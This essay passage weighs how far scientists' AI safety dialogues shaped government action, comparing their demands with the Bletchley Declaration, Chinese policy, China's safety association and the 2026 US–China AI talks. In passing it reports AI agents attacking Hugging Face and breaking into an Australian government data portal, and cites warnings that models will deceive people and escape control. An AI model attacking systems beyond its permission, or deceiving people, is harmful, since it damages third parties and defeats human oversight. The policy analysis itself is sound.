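A press report on the eve of the summit focused on the Chinese signatories, although only four of the nineteen signatories held posts in mainland China. The focus made sense because British politicians were still arguing about whether Chinese officials should attend. The reporter thought the proposals focused more on existential risk than President Biden's new executive order, which covered algorithmic discrimination and effects on jobs, or the EU's planned AI Act, which emphasised rights such as privacy. This is a fair account of the scientists' motives, but less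 so of their proposals, because a government could also use model registration, audits and incident tracking against everyday harms.

The report said the scientists wanted 30% of research budgets spent on safety, but they had asked for at least a third. For a developer with an annual research budget of $9 billion, the difference is $300 million.

It also claimed that several of the Chinese signatories would attend the summit. This is harder to check because the UK government's published list of confirmed guests, updated on 31 October, includes only organisations. Apart from China's government, the Chinese entries are the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI, Alibaba and Tencent. Yi Zeng worked at the Academy of Sciences, so he could have attended under its name. The list does not include Tsinghua University, where Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang worked, or the Beijing Academy of AI, which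 HongJiang Zhang chaired.

The list therefore supports the attendance of at most one Chinese signatory. Others may have come with the government delegation or as guests of another organisation, and the reporter may have heard about their attendance from the scientists themselves. But Concordia AI, whose chief executive was at the summit, listed the same four organisations afterwards and did not mention Tsinghua. By contrast, six of the Western signatories worked at or led organisations on the list (Mila, Berkeley, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI).

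Concordia AI was more interested in the statement's possible effect in China. It called the demand for a fixed share of research money "a powerful proposal" and predicted that the Chinese conveners' standing would make the proposals more appealing there.

### What governments signed at Bletchley Park

On 1 November, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a joint text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023), a Reuters report, described a Chinese vice minister's attendance as a first for Western efforts to manage the technology. The vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, told the opening session that China was willing to talk more about AI safety "with all sides". Rishi Sunak said afterwards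 that he was pleased, and called China's signature "a good start".

The governments agreed with the scientists about much of the danger but were willing to do far less about it. They wrote that frontier models could cause harm through deliberate misuse or problems of control, and that nobody fully understands what these models can do. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

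| Subject | Scientists, October 2023 | Governments, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | Existential risk | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Registration of powerful models | Compulsory | Nothing |
| Evidence of safety | Developers must satisfy regulators | Developers have a "particularly strong responsibility", including for testing |
| Information for governments | Compulsory audits and risk assessments | Encouragement to be transparent |
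| Shutdown | Immediate, for every copy | Nothing |
| Money for safety | A third of AI research budgets | No amount |
| International cooperation | A new coordination process and a network of institutions | Existing forums, more summits and a network of scientific research |

The Declaration uses the word "appropriate" nine times, usually to qualify what might otherwise have been a duty. Countries would "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI, and developers would be encouraged to offer "context-appropriate transparency". A company that refused to let any outsider test its new model would be breaking the law in any country that had adopted the scientists' proposals, but would only be going against the Declaration's encouragement.

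The two texts match most closely on the research network, but the scientists wanted institutions that work on governance as well as research, while the governments promised to support research that "encompasses and complements" what already existed.

A text that 28 governments must all accept will be weaker than one written by a small group who mostly agree already, so the difference doesn't show that ministers read the scientists' proposals and rejected them. Officials had also probably settled most of their wording before the scientists' statement came out, so the similarities and differences between the two texts are weak evidence of how much influence the statement had.

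The stricter ideas did come up at the summit. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), some participants suggested that models might in certain circumstances have to be "proven to be safe before they are deployed", and be presumed dangerous otherwise. Others wanted governments to test models early in training, or wanted an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. Several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually have to become law. Participants also debated open-source models without reaching agreement, and left all these questions for the next summits, in South Korea and France.

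The first two suggestions closely resemble the scientists' clause on red lines, but the British summary does not name who made them, and the ideas were common among safety researchers by then. An off-switch is also narrower than the scientists' shutdown duty, because it stops one system in one power station and leaves every other copy running.

Yoshua Bengio is the clearest link between the two meetings. Britain proposed a report on the state of the science of frontier AI, which all the countries at the summit welcomed, and commissioned Bengio to chair it with advisers from the participating countries. This gave one of the Ditchley conveners an official route to the governments that had signed the Declaration. But Bengio already had a Turing Award and a seat on a UN scientific advisory body, so Britain would very likely have chosen him without Ditchley.

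### Ya-Qin Zhang's claim

Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the conveners, made the boldest claim of influence. He said in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, FAR.AI's press release on the September 2024 Venice round, that many governments, "including China", had used the dialogues' statements as "a critical and credible source of references" for their policies and regulations.

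Zhang was well placed to know, since some of his colleagues at Tsinghua advise the government, but he was praising his own project in its organisers' press release. He named no regulation, and no government other than China's. "References" could mean that an official copied a clause into a draft law, or that someone included the statement in background reading.

The best evidence of influence would be a Chinese document that cites the dialogues or adopts something unusual from them. Compulsory registration would not show influence, because China was already registering algorithms in 2022. A fixed share of research budgets for safety, or a duty to terminate every copy of a dangerous model, would be much better evidence because few others were asking for either.

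Neither demand appears among the official remarks collected in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The memo is advocacy, and its quotations were chosen because they are encouraging, so it is a poor guide to Chinese policy as a whole. But this bias makes the absence more significant, since MIRI had every reason to quote any Chinese official who repeated the scientists' demands.

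### The language of Chinese officials

The memo also contains the best evidence that Chinese officials were concerned about control before the scientists met. In July 2023, three months before the Ditchley meeting, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and called for people to keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". Xi Jinping announced his Global AI Governance Initiative, which includes a demand for human control, on the day the scientists arrived at Ditchley Park. Later Chinese documents that call for human control therefore continue a position China already held.

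Some later remarks sound more like the dialogues. In October 2023 the scientists asked governments to "rein in reckless competition". In January 2025 a Chinese vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, told the World Economic Forum that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious and severe threat that people ignore. However, the two statements share only the phrase "reckless competition", which may have been an interpreter's wording.

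Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 is a slightly better parallel. He wanted stronger measures "to forestall loss of control", including technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The scientists in Venice had asked for early-warning thresholds and emergency plans in 2024, and their successors had met in Shanghai a year before Xi spoke. But these terms are also common in disaster planning, and a government could apply them to AI without outside help. Xi did not mention the parts of the Venice statement that a government would be less likely to think of on its own, such as safety cases or checks on another country's claims.

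The governments did agree on one limit in November 2024, when Xi and Biden said publicly that AI should not have control of nuclear weapons. The list of red lines that the scientists wrote in Beijing that March doesn't include this limit. It covers help with designing weapons of mass destruction, but not control of existing ones. Fynn Heide and his co-authors had advised organisers to keep such dialogues away from military uses of AI.

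Ya-Qin Zhang's claim is therefore unproven but not refuted. The scientists may have influenced the officials who heard them in Beijing and Shanghai, but no public document known so far shows that they did. Chinese officials rarely publish the background papers for a policy, and a private briefing can change what a minister thinks even if none of its wording appears in the policy.

### China's AI safety institute

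There is a stronger case that the dialogues had influence through the people who took part. The China AI Safety & Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. According to MIRI, CnAISDA's leaders include Andrew Yao, Yi Zeng and Xue Lan, who had all taken part in the dialogues.

MIRI dates the association's founding to June 2025, but it had probably existed for some time by then. Singer and colleagues published a history of the association in mid-June, based on dozens of interviews.

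The timing suggests that the dialogues may have contributed to China's creation of an AI safety institute, but China also had an obvious foreign model. In Venice, in September 2024, the participants discussed AI safety institutes and asked every state to have an authority that could respond to AI incidents. By mid-2025 China had an institute, with three of the dialogues' best-known Chinese participants among its leaders. Britain, however, had already announced what it called the world's first AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit, with a Chinese vice minister present. Without the dialogues, China would still have seen other countries set up institutes and wondered who should represent it at their meetings.

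The three men's posts are also poor evidence that the dialogues raised their standing, because all three were already prominent. The organisers of the dialogues and the founders of the association were looking for the same kind of person, and China has few such people.

Their posts matter more for what could happen next. People who helped write some of these statements are now among the leaders of a Chinese institution, so a proposal from London or Venice no longer has to reach it from outside. They have also continued to speak publicly about AI. Yao warned in June 2025 that once large models are intelligent enough "they will deceive people", and called for attention to existential risks. In April 2026 Zeng told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out a catastrophe. On the same panel, Xue called the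 existing agreements on AI fragmented.

As far as is known, the association is not a regulator in the sense of the Venice statement. Singer and colleagues describe it in their title as something China's top AI thinkers built for themselves. It gives the scientists a platform and some official standing, but other parts of the Chinese government hold the power to stop a company from releasing a model.

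### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China had no official talks on AI when the Ditchley meeting took place, but they did by the end of 2026. This is the most important development for which supporters of the dialogues might claim credit.

The new talks began with a summit in Beijing in May 2026, where Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a round on AI safety. Few details followed until 21 September, when China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides had held "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges on AI during trade consultations. According to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side.

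Later that week Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected it to meet by November. China's foreign ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue.

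The warning channel resembles the emergency agreements that the scientists proposed in Venice. It could be very useful if an AI system built in one country attacked a network in the other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that such an attack was not deliberate. A phone number alone would not provide that assurance. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in the same article, wanted to know whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel. The scientists' proposal answered at least part of this, because states would agree on specific warning signs in advance. The governments settled for a simpler arrangement, as they had at Bletchley Park.

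On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing before release was also a central demand of the scientists in London that April.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi asked for more coordination to guard against safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve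 humans, Bessent says* (2026).

That would be a second military red line, after the one on nuclear weapons. It depends on Bessent's description in a television interview. He did not explain what makes an operation "major" or how much a person must do to be "involved", so the word could cover an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of 200 targets.

The November round of the dialogue is separate from the presidents' meeting. On 8 October a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry would not say when the dialogue would first meet or whether senior officials would attend, according to Wallstreetcn. United Daily News, which counted the September exchange as the first round, later reported that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade talks. It remains unconfirmed whether officials met that day and, if so, what they discussed.

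### Whether the scientists helped to bring the talks about

The scientists met in London in April 2026 and told the United States and China that the two countries had a particular responsibility to prevent attacks using AI. The two presidents agreed to talk a month later, and the timing seems to reflect well on the scientists.

A new AI model is a better explanation. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that high-level worries rose in both countries after Anthropic's April release of Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. The scientists in London were probably reacting to the same model when they wrote that AI could exploit weaknesses in every major operating system. If the same event alarmed both groups, their conclusions would be similar even if neither had listened to the other.

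In July, agents built on OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Chinese state media covered the attack widely. That summer, OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had broken into an Australian government data portal. Governments that followed these events had little need for scientists to tell them that a warning channel might be useful.

American motives also had little in common with the scientists'. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, told an audience in July that talks would show Washington China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and "how to exploit" them, Chow reported. Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists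 those restrictions among the tests of a fragile détente.

A finance minister and a vice premier responsible for trade led the AI talks, while the scientists' known official contacts were mostly in science ministries and policy institutes. Someone may have passed on a summary of the London statement, but there is no evidence of it, and Trump and Xi had enough reasons of their own to hold the talks.

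The dialogues could still have helped officials set an agenda, though they would have had less effect on the decision to talk. By 2026 an official looking for subjects to discuss with the other side could find several that prominent Chinese and American experts had already accepted. Using these would save time and lower the risk of proposing something the other side found insulting. Only the people who prepared the agenda could confirm whether the dialogues influenced it.

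### Too close to the Chinese state, or too far from it

One objection to the dialogues is that the Chinese participants cannot speak freely. Their institutes depend on public money, several of them advise the government, and none could expect to criticise it abroad without consequences. On this view, their signatures show what Beijing will tolerate, and Western scientists are naive to treat them as independent opinion. Beijing might even benefit from appearing cooperative while its companies hurry to catch up.

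The objection has some force, but the Chinese signatories were not just repeating official policy. In October 2023 they warned of a risk to humanity's existence and called for the compulsory shutdown of dangerous models, while their government's own Initiative that month included neither. Their closeness to the state is also the main reason to invite them, because a dialogue with Chinese scientists who have no influence in Beijing would be safer for everyone but would have no effect.

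A sceptic can also make the opposite complaint, that these scientists represent only themselves. Yao and Zeng have worried publicly about extinction for years. If their government does not share the worry, foreigners who listen to them will overestimate what China might agree to. Both complaints can be true, since a person can depend on the state for a salary and still disagree with it. A defender can reply that the scientists never claimed to represent China. Whether foreigners misread them depends on what Chinese officials and companies think.

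### Who in China worries about extinction

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, wrote in September 2026 that fear of AI as a threat to human existence is "not central to Chinese AI policymaking", nor part of the country's technology culture. Chinese companies have less computing power than their American rivals and are progressing more slowly, so they think AI that rapidly improves itself is still a long way off. Policymakers seem to agree, and concentrate on supply chains and on getting businesses to use AI.

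Chan adds that officials do worry about AI, but mostly about faked videos of political leaders, chatbots that contradict the official line on Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, emotional dependence on chatbots, and unrest that could threaten the Communist Party. A government with those priorities has little reason to slow down its companies over a danger it thinks is remote.

The statements of 2023 and 2024 show that some eminent Chinese experts share their Western colleagues' fears. A reader could easily take this as evidence about China as a whole, which is a serious problem for the dialogues.

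Chan himself sees limited signs of change, starting with cybersecurity. Chinese officials warned users that OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, could leak their data. After Mythos, the head of China's main security agency warned that AI-led attacks now threatened critical infrastructure. An American security company then used AI to build an experimental tool that could rapidly take over accounts on WeChat, the messaging service with 1.4 billion monthly users. Officials have also begun to talk about loss of control. Xi mentioned it in July, and a senior official at the internet regulator later warned of "extreme loss of control", citing the American incidents.

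This supports the scientists' cause more than it shows that they had influence. Every change on Chan's list followed a recent event, usually an American one, and can be explained without any statement by scientists. This also supports the participants' choice in London to concentrate on criminals and terrorists.

The signatories are more worried about AI than the leaders of either China or the United States. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that superintelligence was almost entirely positive and that his country opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. On the same day, Fox News reported him saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

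Chan advises each country to understand how the other sees the risks before the two debate a treaty. Small private meetings of experts are a reasonable way to do this, provided the experts describe their governments' views as well as their own.

### Red lines and a changing technology

Liu Chong argued in September 2026 that abstract red lines are poorly suited to a changing technology. The Beijing line on cyberattacks illustrates this. Two years after the scientists proposed it, the participants in London thought that criminals with few resources were about to get state-level tools, but nobody had agreed on a test or on what counted as serious damage. A vague line can also do harm. If the United States and China both promised to prevent "undue" power seeking, each could accuse the other of breaking the promise whenever relations were bad.

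On this argument, governments would do better to agree on procedures, such as whom to call after an incident and how to test a model. Procedures are easier to revise, and the United States and China have mostly chosen them.

But a broad prohibition can be combined with specific rules that are updated over time. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, including chemicals that nobody had invented when states signed it. To make the ban enforceable, it also gives inspectors lists of specific substances, which governments can update, as they did in 2019 after the Novichok poisonings in England. A red line on AI could work the same way, with a permanent ban on helping people make weapons of mass destruction and a set of tests that experts revise every few months.

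Liu's objection is therefore strongest against the list as the scientists left it, without tests or anyone to update them. The participants seem to have shared some of this concern, since they added warning thresholds in Venice and did not ask for red lines in London.

### Statements that bind nobody

Five rounds of dialogue have not obliged any company or government to do anything. Zhipu and ByteDance employees could sign a statement in Beijing and return to work the next day under the same rules. A sceptic might say that the meetings are worse than useless, because companies gain a reputation for responsibility without changing what they do, and officials can point to the meetings as proof that somebody is dealing with the problem.

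So far there is no proof that official talks have used the preparation done in unofficial ones. If they never do, the usual defence of unofficial talks, that they help prepare for official ones, is weak.

A better reply is that the governments' own agreements are not binding either, although governments had the power to make them so. The Bletchley Declaration does not bind anyone, and the agreements on nuclear weapons and military decisions are promises between leaders, with no known means of checking them. The scientists' texts at least contain proposals that a legislature could turn into law with some work.

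The dialogues are also cheap. The roughly $2.7 million from their known funders is tiny beside a leading developer's research budget, so even a small chance of improving one official agreement could justify the expense. The worry that companies use the meetings for publicity remains, but the organisers could reduce it by asking each company that signs to name one thing it will change and to report at the next round on whether it did.
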